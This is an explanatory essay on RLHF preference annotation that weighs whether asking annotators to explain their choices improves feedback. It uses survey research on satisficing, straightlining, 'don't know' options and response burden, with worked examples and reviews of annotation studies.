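# Asking annotators to explain their preferences: feedback quality, effort and shortcuts

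## What do annotators do today, and what would a richer interface ask of them?

Preference annotators judge which output of an AI model is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can often tell which of two answers is better when they see both. Developers therefore pay annotators to make a great many of these comparisons and use the judgments to train the model further. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

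Annotators usually state a preference without explaining it. Some developers also ask for reasons, which may improve the data or only tire the annotators, depending mostly on how people behave at work.

### From the annotator's screen to a reward model

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator judges which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Suppose a user has asked how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Answer A says, in two sentences, to blot the stain with cold water and a little wool detergent. Answer B gives eight numbered steps, and step five is to apply bleach, which damages wool. According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the annotator has to take in the conversation, read both answers to the end, find where they differ, weigh each difference, and reduce all of that to one click. If the annotator picks A, the interface records only the question, the two answers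 and that choice.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out what happens next. If several annotators judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the verdicts to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the choices themselves.)

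Getting from choices to scores takes a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 annotators in 100 would choose A. Our annotator chose A, so the training penalty is −ln(0.69), or 0.37, and the update pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the annotator had chosen B, the penalty would have been −ln(0.31), or 1.17, and the update would have pushed the scores toward each other with a bit more than twice the force. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the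 same results.

Two annotators, Ana and Ben, compare the answers to the carpet question. Ana picks A because it is short, and she never read as far as the bleach. Ben thinks A is much too short and would have preferred eight clear steps, but he picks it because B would ruin the carpet. The developer gets two identical records that don't show whether the annotator prefers short answers or objects to bleach. On the next question, where the long answer is correct, Ana and Ben would choose differently. Enough varied comparisons will eventually separate the two reasons, because short answers are not always the correct ones, but this can take a lot of comparisons. *Lecture 8*, a lecture on preference data, lists some of the factors that the single score combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the design of the screen.

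### Five ways to ask for more

A richer feedback interface is an annotation screen that asks annotators for more than their choice of response. The extra questions take five main forms, which projects often combine.

| Form | What the annotator does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | Picks a step on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" | A direction and a size |
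| Ratings by criterion | Scores each answer on correctness, clarity and so on, or ticks boxes for faults | Several numbers per answer |
| Highlighted passages | Marks the text that helped or hurt, sometimes with a reason | The location of each fault or merit (an excerpt rationale) |
| Free-text reasons | Writes a sentence or a paragraph | Prose, which needs further processing before it can train a score |
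| Corrections | Rewrites the answer | A new answer, and a new pair: corrected version over original |

Strength is the easiest of these to collect and use. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators a six-step scale with no option for a tie, to stop them from avoiding a choice, though they could still reject both answers as invalid. One of their training methods multiplies the penalty by the strength, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", and the penalty of 0.37 above would become 1.11. That raised their reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 91.5% to 92.7%. Other projects collect strength and then discard it. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that early work with an eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a plain A or B before training.

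Highlighting takes more effort, though perhaps less than expected. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a prepared list, in addition to choosing the better answer and briefly explaining the choice. The annotators marked about five passages per answer, nearly all of them dislikes. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a new training pair. Annotation took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for a plain choice. These were long answers to deliberately hard questions, so reading probably took up most of the time either way. The same extra half-minute would be a much larger proportional increase for a one-minute task.

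Corrections give the most direct data but are the easiest to do badly. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), some annotators wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on an answer, and others edited the answer to fit the feedback. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened the text by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened it by about 33. The researchers attribute this to deleting being easier than writing.

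### What projects have asked for

Annotators have filled in long forms from early on. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they wrote down how they understood each summary before seeing the original post, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then compared summaries on a nine-point confidence scale, with space for an explanation.

A year later OpenAI built WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Its comparison form asked much more of annotators, because Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, wanted to make the comparison as unambiguous as possible. Annotators first read the question and could flag it as senseless. They then read each answer in turn, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. Finally,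 they compared the two answers separately on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence before giving an overall verdict. Each comparison took around ten minutes, so the roughly 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours in total.

For most of the project, annotators had to complete the whole form only 10% of the time and could otherwise skip everything but the final verdict. Towards the end, they always had to rate unsupported information and coherence as well. Training used only the final verdict, with "better" and "much better" merged. Nakano and colleagues tried having the reward model predict some of the annotators' other answers as a side task, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Any benefit from the claim-by-claim marking therefore came through its effect on the annotator's verdict.

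*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected feedback for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later chatbots. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so each careful reading produced many comparisons. The contractors also rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up or gave harmful advice, but the reward model was trained on the rankings.

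Written reasons became a standard part of some large datasets only later. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries chose among four answers 233,319 times and explained 44% of their choices in free text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked for more. Its guidelines call for ratings of each answer on five axes, twelve checkboxes for specific faults, 50 to 250 words justifying each answer's helpfulness score, and 10 to 50 words on the preference. That comes to 110 to 550 words per pair from each of the three to five people who judged it. The guidelines also forbid copying any AI-generated text.

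### How much of this work is left for people

A developer can now have a language model pick the better answer or score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer.

Synthetic comparisons are also far cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at about one cent. At every matched budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. On general helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, and on summarisation it never caught up. A language model did the scoring, which may favour synthetic data somewhat. But the $1.30 figure understates the cost of human data. It comes from crowdworker costs for an older dataset, yet some of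 the human data is from HelpSteer3, which used specialists and involved hundreds of words per pair. At $28 an hour, a ten-minute comparison costs $4.67.

AI companies still use human annotators. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate, even though they had the strongest models. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as small, and says that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Human judgments seem likely to become fewer, more expensive and concentrated on hard material, which would make it more important to decide what to ask annotators during each one.

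### Pay and agreement

Much preference data has come from crowdsourcing, in which a developer splits a large job into small tasks and offers them online to many people who have no lasting tie to the project. Amazon Mechanical Turk is the best-known marketplace for this. Crowdsourced work often pays a piece rate, a fixed sum per finished task. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on Mechanical Turk earned one cent per comparison. To make $7 an hour at that rate, a worker has to finish 700 comparisons an hour, or about one every five seconds. Other projects pay for time. The 2020 summarisation project and WebGPT paid by the hour, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives rates of $28 to $90 depending on country and education. An hourly wage covers the minute it takes to write an explanation, but under a piece rate the annotator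 spends that minute unpaid unless the rate goes up.

Developers rarely know the right answer to a comparison, so they check annotators in other ways. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the contractor Scale AI slipped in benchmark items on which several trusted annotators had already agreed. The commoner check is inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% among the people who produced their training data. That sounds comfortable until one remembers that two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Kappa statistics correct for this:

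$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If chance agreement is 50%, 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers judged the same 50 pairs for each of two tasks, and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs (kappa 0.58) and 60% of the summary pairs (kappa 0.21). Variants of kappa handle more than two annotators, or count a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" as worse than a smaller one.

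Kappa needs careful interpretation as a measure of quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, it rose from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.878 in the published data because the developers dropped outlying judgments and the pairs on which people disagreed. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on which answer was better (0.47) but almost none on which exact passages to mark. They attribute the low agreement on passages to annotators marking different faults that they might all have accepted. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible test only when annotators are all aiming at one standard. If their job is to represent a population that disagrees, a high kappa may mean the wrong people were hired. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most major RLHF papers gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

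### Two predictions

If Ana, who clicked A without reading as far as the bleach, now had to write a sentence explaining her choice, one prediction is that she would think harder about it. She types "A is better because", finds she has little to add, returns to the text and sees step five. She still chooses A, but on another pair she would have changed her choice, and the developer also learns about the bleach.

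The rival prediction is that Ana treats the sentence as one more chore and takes shortcuts to get it done. She writes "A is clearer and more helpful", which fits almost any pair, and skims the next pair to make up the lost time. Survey researchers call this satisficing, giving an answer that seems acceptable without the effort the best answer would take. She might even drift towards choosing whichever answer is easier to defend in a sentence. The WebGPT team evidently thought annotators might take shortcuts, since their survey asked annotators which ones they had found for doing the task more quickly. Ana hands in a completed form under both predictions, so we can't tell from the completion rate which is right.

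## When do people give an answer that is merely good enough?

Survey researchers explain shortcuts like Ana's by first describing what a careful answer requires. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided answering into four steps. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines them into a judgment, and reports that judgment by choosing one of the available answers.

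To answer the carpet question, Ana has to understand what the developer means by "better", notice the bleach and recall what it does to wool, weigh that against B's extra detail, and click her choice. In survey theory, retrieval means recalling information from memory, but much of what an annotator needs is on the screen. Annotators who miss relevant information have therefore often read poorly, which a developer can partly observe through timing and scrolling.

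### Krosnick's theory

The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) that people cut these steps short when a good answer would take a lot of effort. He called this "satisficing", a word Herbert Simon had applied to problem-solving in general.

Krosnick distinguished two degrees of satisficing. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly and take the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgment and pick whatever looks reasonable, or pick at random. Ana satisficed weakly when she read A, liked that it was short and stopped. She would have satisficed strongly if she had clicked the longer answer without reading either. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, add that strong satisficers look for an answer they could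 easily defend if someone asked, so requesting reasons may not stop them.

The theory names three causes. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the person's ability and motivation rise. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write the relation as:

$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1 \times \text{task difficulty}}{(a_2 \times \text{ability}) \times (a_3 \times \text{motivation})}$$

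The *a* terms are weights. Difficulty, ability and motivation have no common unit, and the ratio can exceed 1, so it is better read as a claim about how the causes combine than as a way to calculate a probability. Suppose all the weights are 1, ability is 2, and difficulty rises from 2 to 3. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.375 for an annotator with a motivation of 4, and from 1 to 1.5 for an annotator with a motivation of 1, which is four times the increase. Extra work should therefore lead to the largest increase in merely good enough answers among people who already care little about the task.

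Requiring an explanation affects both parts of the fraction. It makes the task harder, but it may also motivate annotators by making them feel accountable for their choices. To motivate respondents in this way, Krosnick and Presser suggest occasionally asking them to justify an answer, though they cite no experiment that tested this. We therefore can't tell from the theory which prediction about Ana is right, but it does suggest that occasional requests might create some of the accountability with much less work.

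### How researchers measure the causes

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared the quality of survey answers between groups or conditions. Researchers examined difficulty in 78 of them, most often by comparing question formats or ways to run the survey, such as web and telephone. They examined ability in 64 and usually measured it by education. Only five articles used a test of cognitive skills. Measures of motivation, which researchers examined in 57 articles, were more varied. They included whether the topic mattered to the respondent (15 articles), the length of the interview (nine), accountability (eight) and incentives (four).

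For annotation, difficulty would mean things such as long answers or unfamiliar subject matter, and ability would mean expertise in the subject. Motivation would depend heavily on pay. Few of the articles looked at incentives, probably because most survey respondents are paid little or nothing. The theory is therefore least developed for the factor that annotation projects control most.

Difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57 and ability in 39 of 64. Those effects did not always go in the predicted direction. The multiplication in the formula implies that the causes should interact, but only half of the 64 articles that looked at more than one cause reported that they did.

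### Signs of satisficing

Researchers can't see someone skip a mental step, so they look for patterns in the answers. The last column below shows how many articles in Roberts and colleagues' review had an effect that supported the theory, and how many had one that went against it. Some articles had neither.

| Sign | In a survey | In preference annotation | For / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable option | Choosing from the top of a list | Choosing the left-hand answer | 22 / 6 |
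| Agreement | Agreeing with any statement | Answering "yes" to every question about an output | 8 / 6 |
| Straightlining | Giving every item the same rating | Giving every criterion the same score, or always choosing the longer answer | 15 / 12 |
| "Don't know" | Declining to give an opinion | Pressing "unsure" or skipping the pair | 24 / 8 |
| Random choice | Flipping a mental coin | Clicking without regard to the content | Only two articles measured it |

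People reading a list tend to start at the top and look for reasons to choose each option. Most options are plausible, so they soon find a reason, and by then they may be too tired to give the later ones much thought. Krosnick and Presser report that people in experiments with written options tended to favour the early ones, while nearly all the order effects in spoken questions favour the late ones, which are freshest in memory.

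An annotator who picks the first acceptable answer will favour the one on the left. Developers can randomise the sides, which stops this habit from systematically favouring one source of answers but leaves the errors. Suppose 10% of judgments are left clicks by people who read nothing, and the rest are correct. The better answer is on the left half the time, so 5% of the labels are wrong, and annotators choose the left side 55% of the time. The reward model's input doesn't include which side an answer was on, so it can't learn to prefer the left.

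SurveyEngine's *Detecting speeders and straightliners in DCE data*, a guide to surveys in which people choose between products, counts respondents who always pick the cheapest option as straightliners, along with those who always pick the first. An annotator who always picks the longer answer follows the same kind of rule. This is a bigger problem than always picking the first answer, because length is a property of the text. The reward model can learn to favour it, and randomising which side each answer appears on doesn't help.

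Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Across ten studies that Krosnick and Presser summarise, 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven other studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Krosnick and Presser advise avoiding agree/disagree and yes/no questions altogether, and recommend scales that name the quality being rated, such as "extremely bad" to "extremely good". InstructGPT's eleven yes-or-no questions about each output would be open to this bias. Annotators can't simply answer "yes" to a question like "how well do the sources support this claim?"

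### A straightlining index

*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) reports the classic measurement of straightlining. In the 1980 General Social Survey, interviewers asked about a third of 1,468 American adults to rate how important it was for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 11% gave the same rating to all but one or two.

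Krosnick and Alwin counted equal ratings and also calculated the variance of each person's ratings, which is the average squared distance from that person's own mean. Here are both measures for three annotators who have each scored an answer on six criteria from 1 to 5:

| Annotator | Ratings | Largest share of equal ratings | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0.33 |
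| Ben | 5, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2.00 |
| Cleo | 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4.00 |

Ana's mean is 4. Two of her ratings are one point away from it, so her variance is 2/6, or 0.33. Ben's ratings vary much more. Cleo's vary the most, but she is obviously clicking back and forth between the ends of the scale. Low variance can help identify a lazy annotator who repeats one score, but it misses one who alternates between high and low scores, because alternating produces a high variance.

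In the child-qualities survey, less educated people varied their ratings less, as the theory predicts (the correlation between education and variance was 0.25). But parents did not differentiate more than people without children, though they presumably cared more about the topic. As Krosnick and Alwin removed more of the people who had given uniform ratings, the correlation between valuing self-direction in children and valuing conformity strengthened from −0.12 to −0.47. They took this as evidence that satisficing had hidden a real trade-off. But the removal itself probably caused part of the shift, since the people who remained had rated some qualities above others.

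Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, make a more basic objection. Satisficing can cause straightlining, but it doesn't follow that someone who straightlines is satisficing. A teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. They model each answer a careful person forms as:

$$\text{answer} = \lambda \times \text{true opinion} + \text{random error}$$

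Here λ is the question's validity, or how strongly the answer reflects the true opinion. If several questions measure the same opinion perfectly, a careful person will answer them all identically, and only random error will make the answers differ. Better questions can therefore produce more straightlining, which is giving the same answer to every question. Reuning and Plutzer simulated respondents who all answered carefully, and found this under many common conditions. They also found that deleting these careful straightliners can substantially bias a study's results. In the 2006 wave of the US Health and Retirement Survey, removing everyone who straightlined a five-question life satisfaction scale would have dropped 1,198 people, or 16.4% of the sample.

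Ana might also have scored honestly when she gave a row of fours. Correctness, completeness and helpfulness overlap, and a good answer may deserve the same score on each. In a Dutch survey panel, Schonlau and Toepoel (2015) found that 15% to 40% of people straightlined where identical answers made sense together. Where identical answers didn't make sense, fewer than 2% did so in the first wave. That fits Reuning and Plutzer's view, although a satisficer who wants to look reasonable would also straightline only where it looks plausible. The difference suggests a simple check for annotation forms, which is to include a criterion that a careful annotator would be unlikely to score the same as the others.

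Position is easier to interpret because, if the sides are assigned at random, an honest annotator has no reason always to prefer the left. But a short run of left choices proves little. An honest annotator has about a 1% chance (11/1,024) of choosing the left at least nine times in ten comparisons, so a project with 1,000 honest annotators should expect about 11 of them to do so in their first ten.

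### Should annotators have a "tie" or "unsure" button?

Survey designers long recommended a "don't know" option so that people without an opinion would not invent one. According to Krosnick's theory, however, the option may also give people who do have an opinion an acceptable way to avoid working it out.

Krosnick and colleagues tested this in nine experiments, published in 2002, that offered a "don't know" option to some respondents, chosen at random, and not to others. In the design that Krosnick and Presser describe most fully, interviewers asked whether people would pay a certain amount in extra taxes for an environmental programme, and varied the amount at random. Fewer people should say yes as the amount rises. If withholding "don't know" had forced people to make up answers, those answers would not have depended on the amount, and the group without the option would have been less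 sensitive to it. The two groups were equally sensitive, and offering the option did not make answers more reliable.

Other studies have found similar results. Gilljam and Granberg asked three questions about building nuclear power plants. The first offered a "don't know" option, which 15% of people chose. The later two did not offer it, and only 3% and 4% failed to give an opinion. Most of the people who had chosen "don't know" gave an opinion on the later questions, and their answers predicted how they voted in a referendum on nuclear power some months afterward. Pre-election polls have also been more accurate when interviewers pressed undecided people to say which way they leaned.

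Not all of the evidence favours removing the no-opinion option. In a case Krosnick and Alwin describe, people said whether they thought Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations wanted peace with Israel. The two answers were strongly related when everyone had to give an opinion, but unrelated when people without one could drop out. People without opinions may have given both questions the same answer when they had to respond, or the option may have led people with real opinions to drop out. The data can't separate the two explanations.

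A tie is a judgment that two answers are equally good, so it is more like the midpoint of a rating scale than a "don't know". Krosnick and Presser expected midpoints to attract satisficers but found mixed evidence that they do. In one study they cite, adding a midpoint made ratings more reliable and more valid, because people without one had picked at random between the options on either side of it. This suggests that *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which left out ties to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, may have turned some real ties into random votes for "slightly better". Many such votes would cancel out in training, since a reward model trained on an even split learns to score the answers equally. But a tie button would give the same information with fewer judgments.

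The case for a general "unsure" button is weaker. People press "don't know" because they are torn, did not understand the question, fear having to defend an opinion, or want to answer quickly, and a developer can't tell which from the button press alone. Some respondents take a strongly worded "don't know" option as a sign that harder questions will follow. Krosnick and Presser would rather have people choose and then say how strongly they feel, which a strength scale already lets them do.

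This research is mostly about opinions, however. An annotator who doesn't know whether a drug dose is safe can't work it out by trying harder, and a forced guess may make the reward model less accurate. For specialist material, a button that means "I don't have the knowledge to judge this" seems more useful than "unsure", because the developer can send the pair to someone else.

### When there is no preference to report

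Satisficing theory assumes that the person could have given a better answer with more effort. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described a case where this assumption fails. He compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, and on several issues the correlation was so low that many of the answers looked random. He concluded that many people had no stable opinion on these issues and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

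Tourangeau and Rasinski showed how people can produce an opinion on the spot. They asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% of respondents favoured it. After a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% did, presumably because respondents thought the bill was meant to fight inflation. When the inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire instead, support was 8.8%.

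*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes non-attitudes, where annotators have no real preference, from constructed preferences, which they form on the spot from real considerations and might form differently another day. Someone who gives very different ratings to a chatbot's routine greeting probably has no preference about greetings. An annotator who wavers over a chatbot's neutral reply to a political question may be weighing fairness against directness, so the answer still carries some information. Developers can look for both by repeating questions and checking whether the answers are consistent.

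Neither more effort nor an explanation will help when an annotator has a non-attitude. If Ana has to choose between two interchangeable greetings and say why, she can pick one and then find a reason, perhaps that it "sounds warmer". The developer then gets a label and a plausible explanation, but neither reflects a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons don't have this problem, particularly when one answer is clearly better. The bleach in answer B is harmful whether or not Ana already had an opinion about carpet cleaning. The danger is greatest for questions of tone, harm and political neutrality, and for pairs of answers that hardly differ.

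### A test on annotators

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked for satisficing and other mental shortcuts among workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers read Wikipedia passages of 50 to 250 words and wrote a difficult multiple-choice question about each. The 73 workers wrote 1,225 questions while the researchers recorded their time and keystrokes.

The researchers then calculated several signs of low effort for each annotator, including short working times, short questions, text copied from the passage, repeated wording, and often typing the correct answer as the first option. They also gave annotators cognitive reflection tests, puzzles in which people have to resist an obvious but wrong answer. Of the 59 annotators who had written at least five questions, 49 took the tests. Their scores correlated moderately with the signs of low effort, so the signs seem to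 reflect something about how these people think, as well as how fast they typed.

Annotators who took more shortcuts wrote more questions that were invalid or that a reader could answer by matching words. The researchers also trained models on questions from the third of annotators who scored highest on the combined measure of shortcuts. These models answered 83.4% of the other annotators' questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators. Selecting annotators by copying or short working times gave similar gaps, but selecting them by reuse of the same wording made no difference.

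The results give mixed support to Krosnick's theory. The link with the reflection tests fits the prediction about ability, although the tests may also measure willingness to think hard, which is closer to motivation. The prediction about difficulty found little support. Annotators did not take significantly more shortcuts when passages were longer or had fewer names to ask about, or when they had already written more questions. But no passage was longer than 250 words, and the researchers asked no annotator for more than 32 questions, so nobody faced a very hard or very long job. Passage length may also be a poor measure of how hard it is to write a question.

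The task was to write questions, so the study is a better guide to how people write explanations than to how they choose between answers. An annotator who copies a sentence from the passage to make a question could also copy one from an AI's answer to make a reason, and one who reuses a question template could write "A is clearer and more helpful" repeatedly.

Roberts and colleagues point out that very few studies measure satisficing directly, and most infer it from its signs. When the signs don't appear where the theory predicts, researchers usually conclude that respondents were not satisficing, rather than that the theory is wrong, which makes the theory hard to refute. Annotation projects can do better by mixing in comparisons on which experts have already agreed, varying the difficulty or the pay, and counting the mistakes.

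## Does longer and heavier work make annotators' answers worse?

Annotators who explain every choice do more work on each comparison, and they make many comparisons in a day. When CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators for highlighting and reasons, each pair of answers took only 36 seconds longer, but that adds up to 24 minutes over 40 pairs. If people get careless as they tire, asking for explanations could make the choices themselves worse.

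### Length, difficulty and strain

Response burden is the time, mental effort and strain that a set of questions demands of the person answering. The survey researcher Norman Bradburn split it into four parts in 1977. Yan and Williams (2022), in *Response Burden*, list them as the length of the interview, the effort it takes, how often researchers interview the same person, and how much stress the respondent feels. An outsider can observe all of these except the stress.

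Having to write a sentence after every choice makes an annotator's session longer. It also makes each pair harder, because she has to put into words something she may only have sensed. How strained she feels also depends on other things, such as whether she thinks anyone reads the sentences. In a four-week study of app use that Yan and Williams describe, the number of tasks people did and the time they spent had little to do with how burdensome they found the work. Developers therefore can't infer strain from time spent and have to ask annotators about it. Strain matters because people who feel burdened are more likely to quit a survey or skip questions.

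Annotators' attention may decline during a session and recover overnight. Over several weeks, they may also get bored or settle into a routine that involves little reading. But practice makes them faster and perhaps better. These changes are easy to confuse. If an annotator's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% during each day and recovers overnight, it will average about 85% every week, so a weekly chart would not show the daily decline.

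### What survey experiments found

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and randomized the order of the question blocks, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. According to Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, 75% of people started the 10-minute survey, 65% the 20-minute one and 62% the 30-minute one. Later questions got faster, shorter and more uniform answers, and Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that people skipped them more often. Because the order was random, these differences can't be explained by the later questions being harder. For a project that collects reasons, the shorter written answers are the most worrying effect.

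Short or uniform answers may still be accurate. Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017) tested accuracy more directly in *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*. Respondents rated how much they ate vegetables, fruit and sweets, and how much they exercised, on a scale from "much less than I should" to "much more than I should". The questions were randomly placed either 2.7 or 10.2 minutes into a survey of about 18 minutes. Vegetables are healthy and sweets are not, so the two ratings should be negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.29 among the 363 people who saw the questions early and −0.15 among the 369 who saw them late. The six ratings together explained 25% of the variation in body mass index when given early and 17% when given late.

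That is a large drop for a delay of seven and a half minutes, and tiredness probably didn't cause all of it. The average vegetable rating fell from 4.63 to 3.92 and the fruit rating from 4.20 to 3.46, while the rating for sweets hardly changed. Random clicking would pull an average towards 4, the middle of the scale, but the fruit rating started near 4 and ended further from it. The questions in between may have changed how people thought about their diet. Similarly, an annotator's idea of a good answer could shift after 30 bad ones.

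Hanson and colleagues invited 4,000 Austrian households to take a survey of either 35 or 50 minutes. The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one. Once people had begun, the extra length made no measurable difference. About one in eight web respondents quit partway through either version. Of the 121 questions in both versions, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the short one and 3.4 in the long one. They varied their ratings just as much across 21 questions near the end, and the expected correlation between answers to two opposed statements was no weaker in the long version.

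Perhaps most of the decline happens early, so people are no worse after 50 minutes than after 35. Motivation may matter too. Every household in the Austrian experiment got €5 in advance and another €10 or €25 for finishing, and the invitation gave the expected length. *Effects of questionnaire length* (Sandelin, 2022) similarly reports more error towards the end of questionnaires but less certain effects of length in web surveys. Paid annotators who know how long the work will take probably resemble the Austrian respondents, so an extra quarter of an hour of ordinary comparisons may do little harm, though writing is a different sort of work.

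### The cost of an open question

*How Much is a Box?* (Luebker, 2021) measured what happens when a survey asks for a reason. Visitors to a German salary comparison site had entered their details and were waiting for their results when they were asked whether they would recommend their occupation to a young person. They could choose one of four answers or go straight to the results. Luebker randomly assigned 22,306 visitors to see the question alone, with a small optional box for reasons, or with the same box on the next page.

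Without a box for reasons, 16.6% of visitors skipped the question and went straight to their results, compared with 42.0% when an optional box appeared beside the question. Putting the box on the next page could not discourage people from answering the question, but it raised the share who abandoned the survey from 0.9% to 2.3%. Only 6.7% of the people who saw either box wrote a meaningful reason. With the box beside the question, the survey lost about 3.7 answers to the question for each meaningful reason it collected.

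These visitors wanted salary figures and had no reason to care about the extra question. In a study of online panels that Luebker cites, between 68% and 84% of people gave useful answers to requests of this kind, although the odds fell with each further request. Motivation evidently makes a great difference, and paid annotators should be closer to the panel members. But annotators usually can't leave a required box empty, so reluctant ones have to enter filler or leave the project. Luebker found a little filler, some of it apparently from people who thought they had to write something. When the box had a page to itself, 1.1% of people typed something meaningless, such as "Jfkxndl", compared with 0.6% when it sat beside the question.

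Luebker's results favour asking for the choice first and the reason on the next screen. This may help less in annotation, because after a few pairs annotators know they will be asked for a reason.

### Workers who stayed for months

Survey respondents answer once, while annotators may do the same task for months. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) expected such workers to get worse. They examined three jobs on Mechanical Turk: describing parts of images, writing questions and answers about images, and checking other people's questions and answers. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks. A description or answer counted as accurate if most of the other workers who checked it accepted it, and a checker counted as accurate when voting with the majority. Variety is the share of two-word sequences that a worker had not recently used.

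| Job | Workers | Accuracy, start to end | Variety, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% to 96.6% | 82.4% to 78.4% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% to 87.5% | 60.7% to 54.0% |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% to 89.0% | (no writing) |

Accuracy barely changed, and checkers got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to 3.4, apparently because they had learned the task. Hata and colleagues classed only about 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers as satisficers, people who had started writing phrases that would fit almost any picture.

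The 7% and 2% figures depend on a rather lenient cut-off. A worker counted as a satisficer only if their variety was as far below the average as the most varied worker's was above it, so one unusually inventive worker would have shrunk the count. Accuracy is also a weak test of effort here, because a bland description can be accurate, and so can a bland explanation such as "A is clearer and more helpful". The small drop in variety is therefore more relevant to written explanations than the steady accuracy.

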